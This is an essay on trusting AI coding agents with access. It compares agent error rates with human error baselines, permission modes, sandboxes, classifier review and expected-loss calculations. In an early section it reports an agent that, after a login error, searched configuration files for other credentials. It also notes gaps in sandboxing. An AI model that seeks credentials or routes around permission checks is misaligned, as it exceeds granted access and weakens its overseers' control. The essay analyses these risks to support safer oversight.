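# Trust in AI agents and the human error baseline

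## The claim and the terms it uses

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work in many steps by running commands, editing files or calling other services. A developer makes a request in ordinary language, such as a bug report from a customer, and the agent works on it with little or no further help. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, divides the work into three overlapping phases. The agent gathers context by searching the project's files, takes action by editing them, and verifies the result, for instance by running tests.

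People who let an agent work unsupervised often justify it by saying that they make mistakes too, and that the agent makes fewer. That may well be true for some tasks. But this only compares how often things go wrong, when the decision is about what the agent may access or change.

### What an agent can reach

Access means what an agent is technically able to read, change or delete, whether or not the task needs it. The narrowest useful access is to the project folder, which holds the program's code. Most agents also get a shell, a text interface for running programs, which can let them install software, delete files well outside the project or contact other computers. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that identify a user to other services. Developers commonly keep them in configuration files, so an agent with a shell can often find them without being explicitly given them.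 Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens it could use. With the right credential, an agent can reach production systems, the live servers and databases that customers depend on.

Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that one wrong action can damage, given the access held. A bad edit to a project file usually does little harm because version control keeps the earlier copy, but the same carelessness with a production password could wipe out customer records. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat reversibility as a property of the task and argue that deleting a database calls for stricter limits than drafting an email. An agent can also misjudge the blast radius, for example by mistaking a shared resource for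 a test copy. Anthropic lists this type of mistake among the main reasons for dangerous actions.

### The permission settings

Coding agents come with settings that determine which actions run freely. The names differ between products, but there are four basic arrangements.

The simplest approach is to ask each time. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read files freely, but before most edits, shell commands and network requests, the program pauses and shows a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve that one action. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends this mode for sensitive work. A looser variant lets the agent edit files in the project folder without a prompt, and the developer reviews the changes afterwards.

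A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for its agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask to go further. By default, Codex can edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there, and the same limits apply to any program it starts. This protection does not depend on anyone's attention, but it has gaps. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command in Claude Code can still delete the folder the agent is working in, and that by default the agent can retry a command outside the sandbox, subject to any approval rules the user has set.

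With an automatic check, a second AI model reviews actions in place of the person. In Claude Code, this feature is called auto mode and the second model is called the classifier. The program first applies any rules the user has written. It then allows reading and most edits inside the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic's engineers strip out the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. By default, the classifier blocks many actions, including production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and the sending of sensitive data to outsiders. It allows the agent to install software that the project already lists and to push code to the project's main branch. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the permission prompts normally return.

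Auto-review is Codex's counterpart to Claude Code's auto mode. OpenAI keeps the reviewer separate from the working agent because the agent is trained to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. By late November 2026, auto mode was the default for Claude Code's interactive terminal sessions on every plan, though Anthropic still warned users that it does not guarantee safety.

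Finally, a developer can turn the checks off. In Claude Code this setting is called "dangerously skip permissions", and it lets nearly every command run immediately, with a few exceptions, such as a prompt before the agent deletes the user's home directory. Anthropic tells users to use the setting only in containers and virtual machines, which are isolated so that the agent cannot damage the host computer. Even so, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start without checks.

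The sandbox is the only one of these arrangements that changes what the agent can reach. The others determine who, if anyone, reviews an action before it runs, and do not change the blast radius.

### The argument and its two forms

Written out, the reasoning of a developer who hands over access goes like this:

1. The agent errs less than I do at this work.
2. My organisation trusts me with this access.
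3. So the agent may have this access too.

The first premise compares the agent with a human error baseline, which is the error rate of the person or group that would otherwise do the same work. The second is usually just a fact about the developer's job. Even if both are true, the conclusion also requires a rule that anything that makes errors less often than a trusted person deserves at least that person's access. Hardly anyone states this rule, though it is the source of most of the difficulty.

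In this version the agent is the one who acts. There is another version, in which an automatic check is the one who reviews:

1. The check lets through fewer dangerous actions than I do when I answer permission prompts.
2. My organisation accepts my approval as enough for the agent to act.
3. So it should accept the check's approval as enough.

The two versions are easy to confuse, since both end with a person doing less. The first depends on the agent's error rate, and the second on the checker's miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. An agent might write better code than its user while its checker is poor, or be reckless while its checker outperforms a bored human reviewer. The reviewer version also has the more modest conclusion, because it takes the agent's access as given and changes only who or what reviews its actions.

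### Two developers' accounts

*Dangerously Skip Permissions*, a developer's post from February 2026, shows the first version in practice. The developer stopped writing code after Anthropic released its model Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, stopped reviewing code after Opus 4.5 in November, and turned off the permission prompts after Opus 4.6 in February. At each stage, the developer asked why a human was still the limiting factor, and the usual answer was a lack of trust in the models.

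In place of the human review, the developer checks the program's outputs, a second instance of Claude comments on each proposed change, a test server runs the new version before customers see it, and Claude searches the production logs for problems every day. The developer never claims that Claude makes fewer mistakes than a person. Claude works from a separate user account that can change files only in its own and shared folders. It has its own credentials, most of them read-only, and a browser with none of the developer's logins. The post describes this as enough to stop "a bumbling intern" from destroying anything important. The developer therefore reduced review because the models had improved, but set Claude's access on the assumption that it would still make mistakes.

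Jim Fisher, an engineer at the software company Granola, would extend that approach to everyone. In *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, he points out that companies do not read every script their employees run. They give each employee an account with limited rights, which balances the need to get work done against the chance that the person will make a mistake, turn hostile or lose a laptop. This is a problem for the second premise of the argument, because on this view a low error rate was never the whole reason for a person's access. Fisher also argues that developers who skip the permission prompts are safer, because they are then forced to restrict the agent's credentials. That seems too optimistic, since the setting does not stop a developer from using it on a laptop full of production keys.

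The software writer Rick Hightower (2026) makes the reviewer version of the claim in *Claude Code*, a newsletter article about the switch to auto mode. He says that many drivers believe they are safer than full self-driving mode, and that the data show they are wrong. He argues that auto mode is likewise much safer than a developer who approves commands by hand. His evidence is Anthropic's own study, in which paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and the automatic check caught 89%.

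The strength of the comparison with cars depends on which cars are meant. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, has reasonably strong figures for the robotaxi company Waymo. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the IIHS reports that the company's vehicles covered about 50 million driverless miles with a crash involvement rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo claims a 90% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles, but Fortune (2026) presented that claim alongside transport researcher David Zipper's view that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver.

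"Full Self-Driving", however, is a Tesla product, and Tesla's numbers are less reliable. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman objects that the company leaves out crashes in which a car may need towing but no airbag opens, while the human baseline includes them. He thinks this probably undercounts Tesla's crashes relative to those of human drivers. Electrek has since reported on a Reuters investigation that found the statistics deeply flawed.

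A more basic problem with the analogy is that a self-driving car replaces the driver, which makes it a case of the agent as actor, whereas auto mode replaces the person who watches the driver. The closer equivalent would be an automatic brake that takes over from a driving instructor. Evidence that self-driving cars drive well doesn't show whether such a brake works.

Hightower limits the conclusion, adding that "the classifier is not a policy". If a company's security rules require a developer to approve each action, the company breaks those rules by letting the classifier approve actions instead. Anthropic's engineers also distinguished between baselines when they introduced auto mode. They called it a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, and "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action carefully.

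### Calibrated trust

Research on automation had terms for these problems before coding agents existed. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from trust. Giving an agent a password is reliance, and a developer under deadline pressure might do it with very little trust.

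Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse. In one of Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of the system's capabilities and leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. A developer who insists on approving an AI agent's every harmless command may be undertrusting it.

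Calibration also depends on what the person trusts the agent to do. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that follows the capabilities of particular functions rather than those of the whole system. This is why the words "at this work" matter in the first premise. Someone who has watched an agent write good code for months may judge its coding accurately and still overtrust it with a database migration.

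People seem to carry trust across tasks in this way. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy was fixed separately for each task. Participants whose estimate of that accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they revised their estimates in the right direction, but at roughly half the rate expected under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. Their decisions to rely on the AI followed these estimates more closely than their confidence in themselves. Participants accepted or rejected single answers, a much smaller step than handing over credentials, so the effect may differ in size for agents.

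The first premise also concerns the person. Tomašev and colleagues include awareness of one's own capabilities in the calibration of trust, because the alternative to delegating a task is often to do it oneself. A developer who judges the agent correctly can therefore still get the comparison between the agent and themselves wrong by misjudging their own abilities.

### What the argument leaves unstated

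Suppose that the developer has both halves right, and the agent really does err less. The step from there to equal access still rests on five assumptions:

- Same severity: the agent's errors cost no more on average than the person's.
- Same number of actions: the agent acts no more often than the person would have, because a lower error rate spread over many more actions can still produce a larger total loss.
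- Independent errors: a mistake by one agent does not make the same mistake more likely in other copies of the model, including any copy that reviews the work.
- Enough evidence: the agent's record is long enough, and close enough to the task in hand, to reveal rare errors with very large losses.
- Unchanged checking: people go on examining the agent's work as carefully after months of good results as they did at the start.

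## How often people err, and which person sets the baseline

Those assumptions matter only if the first premise is true, and checking it requires an error rate for the person as well as for the agent. Most developers have never measured their own error rate. Safety engineers have estimated human error rates since the 1950s, first for weapons work and later for nuclear plants, and their methods show how much the rate depends on who is working and under what conditions.

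### How engineers estimate human error

The basic measure is the human error probability, which is the number of errors of a given kind divided by the number of opportunities to make that error. A technician who leaves a valve in the wrong position 3 times in 1,000 has an error probability of 0.003. The number of opportunities is usually harder to establish than the number of errors. Companies write up an incident in which someone ran a command on the wrong database, but few of them count how often people ran it correctly.

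Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US nuclear regulator, put ordinary performance at between one error in 100 and one in 1,000. They put exceptionally good performance at one in 10,000 or even one in 100,000, and poor performance at one in ten or worse. They also say that people are much less reliable than typical hardware, and that it is unrealistic to lower the estimates to satisfy a regulator.

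The method with the longest record of use is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Alan Swain and colleagues developed it at Sandia National Laboratories, and the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* describes it. The analyst splits a job into steps and looks up an error probability for each in a table. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for stress, experience, and whether failing one step makes failing the next more likely. Adding up the probabilities of every path that ends in failure gives the probability of failing the whole job.

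The Energy Institute's *Human reliability analysis* (2011), a briefing note for industry, gives two examples from the THERP tables. Someone choosing from a panel of similar controls, distinguished only by their labels, picks the wrong one with a probability of 0.003, though the true figure may range from 0.001 to 0.009 depending on conditions. Someone carrying out a check fails to do it correctly with a probability of around 0.05.

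The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), from 1985, is quicker. It gives a starting probability of error for each of nine general types of task, and a maximum multiplier for each of 38 conditions that make errors more likely. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) reports that unfamiliarity with a task can make an error about 17 times more likely, and time pressure about 11 times. Distraction multiplies the risk by up to 4. People are 2.4 times as likely to err at their worst hour, around 3 a.m., as at their best, around 4 p.m., and each 24 hours of lost sleep multiplies the risk by a further 1.2.

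A condition rarely applies in full, so the analyst judges what proportion of it is present and calculates:

effect = (maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1

The Energy Institute gives the example of a crane crew moving a container over pipework that holds flammable gas. HEART classes this as shifting a system to a new state by following procedures, with some checking, and gives it a starting error probability of 0.003. The analysts thought the crew would be under some time pressure, though not extreme, and chose a multiplier of 6, which is what the formula gives when half of the condition is present: (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6. The estimated error probability is then 0.003 × 6 = 0.018, or 18 errors per 1,000 lifts. The analysts judged this unacceptable and recommended relieving the time pressure, improving communication and changing how the crew checks its equipment.

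These numbers are rough. HEART's starting error probability for a complex task requiring high comprehension and skill is 0.16, and extreme time pressure would raise that to 1.76, which analysts have to cap at 1. Restoring a service from a checklist looks like the crane task, while debugging an unfamiliar system looks more like the complex one, and choosing between them changes the estimated error probability about fiftyfold. The evidence also comes from other trades. THERP draws on reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing, along with expert judgement. When Bell and Williams reviewed some 25,000 papers to check HEART's conditions, only 180 met their standard of evidence. They left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, in some cases because they found no new evidence against them.

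So neither method can supply a developer's error rate, but they do give a sense of how much the rate for the same task changes with the person or the circumstances.

### Who "I" refers to

A developer who says an agent makes fewer mistakes "than I do" could be comparing it with themselves on a good afternoon, themselves at the end of a bad night, or a typical colleague. The table below applies HEART's figures to a job like the crane crew's, such as restoring an earlier version of a service by following written steps. The results are illustrations, not measurements.

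| Who does the job | Calculation | Errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A practised engineer, rested and unhurried | 0.003 | 3 |
| The same engineer under moderate time pressure | 0.003 × 6 | 18 |
| The same engineer, hurried, at 3 a.m. after a night without sleep | 0.003 × 6 × 2.4 × 1.2 | 52 |
| A rested colleague who is new to the task | 0.003 × 17 | 51 |

HEART multiplies the effects of the conditions as if they were independent, which may exaggerate the figure in the third row. Even so, an agent that made 20 errors per 1,000 on this job would be far worse than the engineer at their best, about level with the engineer in a hurry, and much better than either of the other two. Whether an agent errs less than a particular person therefore depends on the conditions that person is working under, and the answer can change between 3 a.m. and the next afternoon.

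The sensible baseline is the person who would otherwise have done the work at that time. For an emergency repair at night, that may well be an exhausted engineer, so the agent should be held to that lower standard. A planned database migration can wait until the afternoon, so a rested engineer is the fairer baseline. Company-wide permissions apply to everyone in a role, so their baseline should include people who joined last week.

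### Why the team is often the right comparison

Organisations rarely let one unaided person do a job that could cause serious harm. In the crane example, a supervisor signs off the lifting equipment, colour codes show what load it can bear, and the crew raises the container half a metre as a test before moving it. Software teams have similar safeguards, including code review, automated tests and backups. When a developer says "my organisation trusts me with this access", the organisation is usually trusting both the developer and the safeguards.

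Review is the easiest safeguard to measure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI use. The rate was typically lower for pull requests that used AI, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

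A formal review can be cursory, however, and reviewers now comment less. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 rate on pull requests without visible AI use, and to 36% on those with it. The same team was therefore probably a stricter standard in 2024 than it is today, so it helps to specify the year when comparing an agent with a team's usual practice.

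How much a second person helps depends on whether they would make the same mistake as the first. The hurried engineer from the table errs 18 times in 1,000. If a reviewer misses one error in twenty, and the two are fully independent, about 0.9 errors per 1,000 get through (0.018 × 0.05 = 0.0009). But a reviewer often shares the engineer's assumptions or takes the engineer's word for something. SPAR-H, a simpler method used in nuclear risk assessment, corrects for this, and Kelly and Boring's course includes its worksheets. With moderate dependence, a miss probability of *p* becomes (1 + 6*p*)/7, so the reviewer misses 19% of the errors instead of 5%, and about 3.3 per 1,000 get through. With high dependence, it becomes (1 + *p*)/2, and about 9.5 per 1,000 get through.

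SPAR-H also treats a third failure in the same sequence as at least moderately dependent on the earlier ones, and a fourth as at least highly dependent, so each additional checker adds less protection. Even for a single checker, a miss rate of one in twenty may be too low, since the paid testers in Anthropic's study missed most of the planted dangerous commands.

Under the moderate assumption, an agent working alone could make no more than about 3 errors per 1,000 if it were to match the hurried engineer and the reviewer together. An agent that made 10 errors per 1,000 would make fewer than the engineer's 18, but about three times as many as the two people it replaced.

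Comparing the agent with an individual engineer is still reasonable if the agent's changes go through the same review, tests and backups as the engineer's did, and if those safeguards catch the agent's mistakes equally well. A developer who works alone with no reviewer has no team to compare the agent against. The comparison is misleading when the agent is measured against one person but allowed to skip the safeguards that applied to that person's work.

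It also matters who chooses the baseline. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) mathematically models how a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. In its illustrative example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12. Suppose that the effort of doing the task by hand counts as a loss of 2.5 for the worker, and that the institution bears 0.3 of that loss.

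- The worker's payoff from doing the task is 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0. Delegating it without checking yields 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1.
- The institution's payoff is 0.75 × 14 − 0.25 × 12 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75 if the worker does the task, and 0.65 × 14 − 0.35 × 12 = 4.9 if the worker delegates it unchecked.

The worker benefits from delegating to an AI that errs more than they do because it saves them effort, while the institution bears the extra errors. This requires no bias or misjudgement. A worker who caught every AI error and redid those tasks by hand would raise the success rate to 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.75, or about 91%, which is better than either alone. But in the model, workers who are poor at spotting errors have little reason to try. The payoffs are invented, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. It does give a reason to be wary when the person who saves the effort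 also decides whether the agent is good enough.

### How well people know their own error rate

In 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray used a simulated pasteurisation plant to study how operators choose between manual and automatic control. Operators generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves, and took manual control when the reverse was true. Two developers with the same accurate opinion of an agent may therefore give it very different amounts of work, because one is less confident in their own ability.

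More recent evidence leaves the role of self-confidence uncertain. Biswas and colleagues report in their abstract that self-confidence reduced reliance when beliefs about the AI's accuracy were held constant, but in their introduction they report no such effect.

There is little direct evidence on how accurately developers estimate their own error rates, but there are reasons to expect them to do it badly. Kelly and Boring point out that people make errors all the time, that most have no consequences, and that people often correct them on the spot. Such errors are easy to forget. In the same course, they warn that even subject experts are not necessarily good at estimating probabilities, and they recommend using several experts and training them first.

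In two experiments, programmers using AI misjudged their own performance. In a 2022 Stanford study, Neil Perry and colleagues gave some participants an assistant based on an early OpenAI coding model. Those participants wrote less secure code than the ones without it, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. In 2025, the evaluation group METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them about 20% faster. Both studies used tools that are now well out of date, and the second measured speed rather than errors.

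People who trust an agent only if it errs less than they do can misjudge the comparison in either direction. They will hold the agent to an unfair standard if they forget their own small mistakes, and after a bad week they may hand over work that they would have done better themselves.

### One company before and after coding agents

The most detailed evidence from ordinary work comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers mainly used Claude Code and Cursor, an AI code editor.

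The average active developer's output doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to colleagues whose use had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase happened for all developers at the same time, so the data can't show whether AI caused it. Developers do not seem to have raised the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

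As far as the company's records could show, quality did not decline. He and colleagues counted reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests across the company, and they did not become a larger share of a developer's work after that developer adopted AI. The researchers also checked whether developers had to fix problems caused by AI-authored changes. In the two weeks after merging such a change, a developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

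This is real evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and anyone who predicted that doubling output with AI would fill the codebase with obviously broken changes should take it seriously. It is weaker evidence that the agents err less than people, because a revert rate misses a good deal:

- A revert requires someone to notice the problem and choose to undo the change. Developers often repair a fault with a new pull request instead. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for pull requests overall, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or for new ones in AI-written code.
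- A share can hide a growing total. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, but the share didn't go up because other pull requests grew faster.
- It does not measure severity. Undoing a misplaced button and undoing a change that corrupted customer records count as one revert each.
- It covers only changes that go through a pull request. If an agent deletes a production database from the command line, there is nothing to revert.

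The safeguards also changed during the study. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment in a review fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. With less human scrutiny, reviewers may have missed faults they would once have caught, although the automated reviewers may have caught others. The study therefore compares one whole system of people, tools and checks with an earlier one, and cannot isolate the agent's error rate or the developer's.

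He and colleagues also summarise other research on AI-written code, and the results are mixed. Pull requests written by agents merge faster than those written by people, but projects accept fewer of them. Agents' code also gets rewritten more later. Open-source projects that adopted Cursor sped up in the short term, but their code grew more complex in the long term. However, a controlled experiment found that code developed with AI was no harder for other developers to build on.

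None of these measures counts defects or security flaws per change for people and agents doing the same work. The Stanford experiment had a human control group, and the group with AI did worse on security, but its assistant was several generations older than today's agents. Comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers can start from a crash rate per mile. A developer who claims that a current agent makes fewer mistakes than people has no such figure, and will usually have to measure both error rates on their own work.

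## When a lower error rate means a lower loss

If a developer has measured both error rates and the agent's is lower, turning the agent down looks like a mistake, and a large body of research supports that view. Since the 1920s, psychologists and sociologists have compared expert judgement with simple formulas for predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner will break parole, and the formulas have usually done at least as well.

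### The case for using whatever errs less

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces this research to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored each man by counting favourable and unfavourable factors from a list of 21, such as the nature of the crime and the number of previous offences. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They predicted success on parole slightly better than Burgess's scores did, but they were much worse at predicting failure and left many cases undecided.

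Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 such comparisons, and the statistical method equalled or beat the experts in all of them. Grove and Meehl later summarised 136 studies, covering medical diagnosis, job performance, bankruptcy and many other subjects. They counted a difference only if it was at least about as large as the gap between hit rates of 60% and 50%. The formula won in 64 studies, the experts won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly equal. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information used in the formula and more. The experts' experience made little or no difference. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

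People often reject the better method anyway. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants forecast either the success of business students or the number of airline passengers leaving each US state. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, which in most of the experiments were their own. The human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for the students, and 90–97% more for the airline passengers.

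Participants who saw the model's results before choosing were less likely to bet on it than those who didn't. This held even in the groups that saw the human and the model side by side, where 83% of participants saw the model outperform the human. Seeing the model make small mistakes reduced people's confidence in it, but seeing a human make larger ones mostly didn't reduce confidence in the human. Participants with no experience of the airline task also far overestimated the model, expecting it to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly when it ranked only 6 perfectly.

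An engineering manager who bans an agent after one bad edit but forgives a colleague for a worse one could well be making the same mistake. If the agent is better at the work, banning it leads to more bugs.

This aversion is not universal. MIT's *How we really judge AI* contrasts the 2015 result with a well-known 2019 paper that found people preferred advice from AI. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, which found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not call for personal treatment. Programming seems to meet both conditions, so developers may be more inclined to trust an agent than this older research suggests.

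### What those experiments held constant

The research is strong evidence against trusting one's own judgement over a better record, but weaker evidence for giving an agent access, because almost none of it concerns how much harm the errors do. Hit rates and correlations give a wrong prediction that hurts nobody the same weight as one that ruins somebody. Even in the parole study, choosing between the psychiatrists and the count depends partly on whether it is worse to release a man who reoffends or to hold one who would not have.

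In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the right answer, so missing by 6 percentiles cost as much as missing by 60. The worst outcome was earning no bonus. Under those rules, the better choice was the forecaster that erred less often. Choosing the human instead of the model cost participants about 40 cents on average, out of a possible $10.

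In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) varied the stakes only in the story they told participants. They asked 143 German students to choose between an algorithm that succeeded 70% of the time and a human expert who succeeded 60% of the time. When the task was driving passengers, reading medical scans or assessing criminal cases, 49% of the students rejected the algorithm. When it was matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather, 29% did. The payment for success was €4 in every scenario, so rejecting the algorithm always cost an expected 40 cents.

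Filiz and colleagues call this "the tragedy of algorithm aversion", since people avoided the better option most often where it seemed to matter most. That is a fair description of the game the students were playing. A real hospital, though, would need to know not only the success rates of 70% and 60% but also whether the algorithm's failures were mostly unnecessary follow-up scans or mostly missed tumours. Some of the students may have been cautious in a way that would be sensible in a hospital but could not help them in the game.

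### The loss formula and the break-even condition

The missing quantity is severity, the loss that one error causes. The expected loss from a body of work is:

expected loss = number of actions × error rate × mean severity

Safety engineers have long used the same multiplication. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) bases its safety score for agents on Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick's 1981 definition of risk, multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity.

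Anyone who compares only error rates is assuming that the other two terms are equal. Suppose instead that the person and the agent take the same number of actions, that the person errs at rate *p*, and that the agent errs *k* times less often, at rate *p*/*k*. The agent's expected loss is lower when

(*p*/*k*) × agent's mean severity < *p* × person's mean severity

which simplifies to

agent's mean severity < *k* × person's mean severity.

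An agent that errs one-fifth as often as a person causes a lower total loss as long as its errors are, on average, less than five times as severe. If the agent errs 1/*k* as often per action but takes *m* times as many actions, the mean severity of its errors must be less than *k*/*m* times the person's.

Suppose a person makes an error once in 100 actions, at a cost of $200 each time, and an agent makes one once in 500. 99% of the agent's errors also cost $200, but the other 1% cost $200,000, perhaps because the agent wipes a customer database. The agent's average cost per error is 0.99 × $200 + 0.01 × $200,000 = $2,198. These figures are invented, and real costs have to come from sources such as incident reports.

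| | Person | Agent | Agent, working ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per month | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| Errors per month | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Mean cost of an error | $200 | $2,198 | $2,198 |
| Expected loss per action | $2.00 | $4.40 | $4.40 |
| Expected loss per month | $2,000 | $4,396 | $43,960 |

The agent makes errors one-fifth as often as the person but loses more than twice as much money. Its average loss per error is $2,198, well above the $1,000 at which it would break even with the person. About $4.00 of its $4.40 average loss per action comes from the $200,000 errors, which happen once in 50,000 actions. To match the person, the agent would have to keep these errors below about one in 250 of its mistakes, or keep the same mix of errors and make only one in about 1,100 actions. A backup that made the database quick to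 restore could bring the agent's loss below the person's without improving the agent.

The last column shows the effect of speed. An agent that does ten times as much work makes twice as many mistakes as the person, despite its lower error rate. Its break-even mean error drops to $100, so it would lose more than the person even if each error cost the usual $200. The extra work is presumably worth something, and a company might accept twice the losses for ten times the output. But the argument for the agent then depends on the value of that output rather than on the claim that it makes fewer mistakes.

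Error rates for the person and the agent also need to be measured over the same unit of work. An agent may run thirty commands to finish a job that a developer would count as one change, so comparing the agent's error rate per command with the developer's rate per change will make the agent look more reliable than it is.

### People have expensive errors too

The example is unfair to the agent in one respect, since the person in it never makes a $200,000 mistake. Real engineers have deleted production databases. If 1% of the person's errors were that expensive, as with the agent, the person would lose about $22 per action, five times as much as the agent. The two would lose the same amount if about one in 830 of the person's errors cost $200,000. Few developers could say whether their own rate is above or below that, though it determines whether they or the agent would lose less.

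Weighing errors by severity can also favour the AI. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on real questions that generalist doctors had sent to specialists. A panel of 29 physicians rated the balance of benefit and harm for 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Following the AI's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the best system and 24.6% with the worst, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

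The same researchers then gave cases to 101 US physicians, with and without AI. Their score penalised severe errors more heavily than mild ones. Physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but still below leading models working alone, partly because they left out good suggestions the AI had made. A hospital that refused to use these systems for fear of dangerous errors would probably cause more harm than it prevented.

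This result is weak evidence about agents with production access. More than 80% of the severe errors in the study were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, and the AI only gave advice. An agent that can write to a database can do damage directly, before anyone can disagree.

The severity scale also matters. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations of an agent's constraints at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, for low, medium or high severity. The worst violation therefore counts only four times as much as the mildest, whereas the two kinds of error in the dollar example differ by a factor of 1,000. If the $200 errors count as low and the $200,000 errors as high, the agent's mean severity is 0.2575 and the person's is 0.25. The agent then looks almost five times safer than the person, although it loses more than twice as much money. A three-step scale is reasonable for comparing agents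 on a benchmark, but it cannot show whether an agent's rare, severe errors outweigh its accuracy.

The formula also has to use the right party's losses. If a developer's agent wipes a customer database, the developer might lose a weekend, while the company loses customers, so the formula should include the company's losses. The model by Huang and colleagues has the same mismatch.

### When the average is the wrong number

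Expected loss is an average over many repetitions, and a single company may never see a loss close to it. When the agent in the example takes 10,000 actions, its expected loss is $43,960, but almost no month ends with a loss near that figure. There is about an 82% chance that no $200,000 error occurs, in which case the agent loses around $4,000, compared with the $20,000 a person would have lost on the same number of actions. If such an error does occur, the loss is over $200,000. Most developers in this position would conclude from experience that the agent saved them money.

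The average is still a sensible guide for a company with $20 million in the bank, because it can absorb a $200,000 loss. A company with $150,000 would close after the same loss, so it would have no later months in which the agent's savings could make up for it.

An agent can pass the break-even test and still be a bad choice for such a company. Suppose that only one in 500 of the agent's errors costs $200,000, instead of one in 100. Its errors then cost about $600 on average, and its expected loss is $1.20 per action, compared with $2 for the person. At 1,000 actions a month, the company saves an average of about $800 a month by using the agent. But it also has a nearly 5% chance each year of being wiped out, or about 38% over ten years. The person's $200 errors carry no comparable risk.

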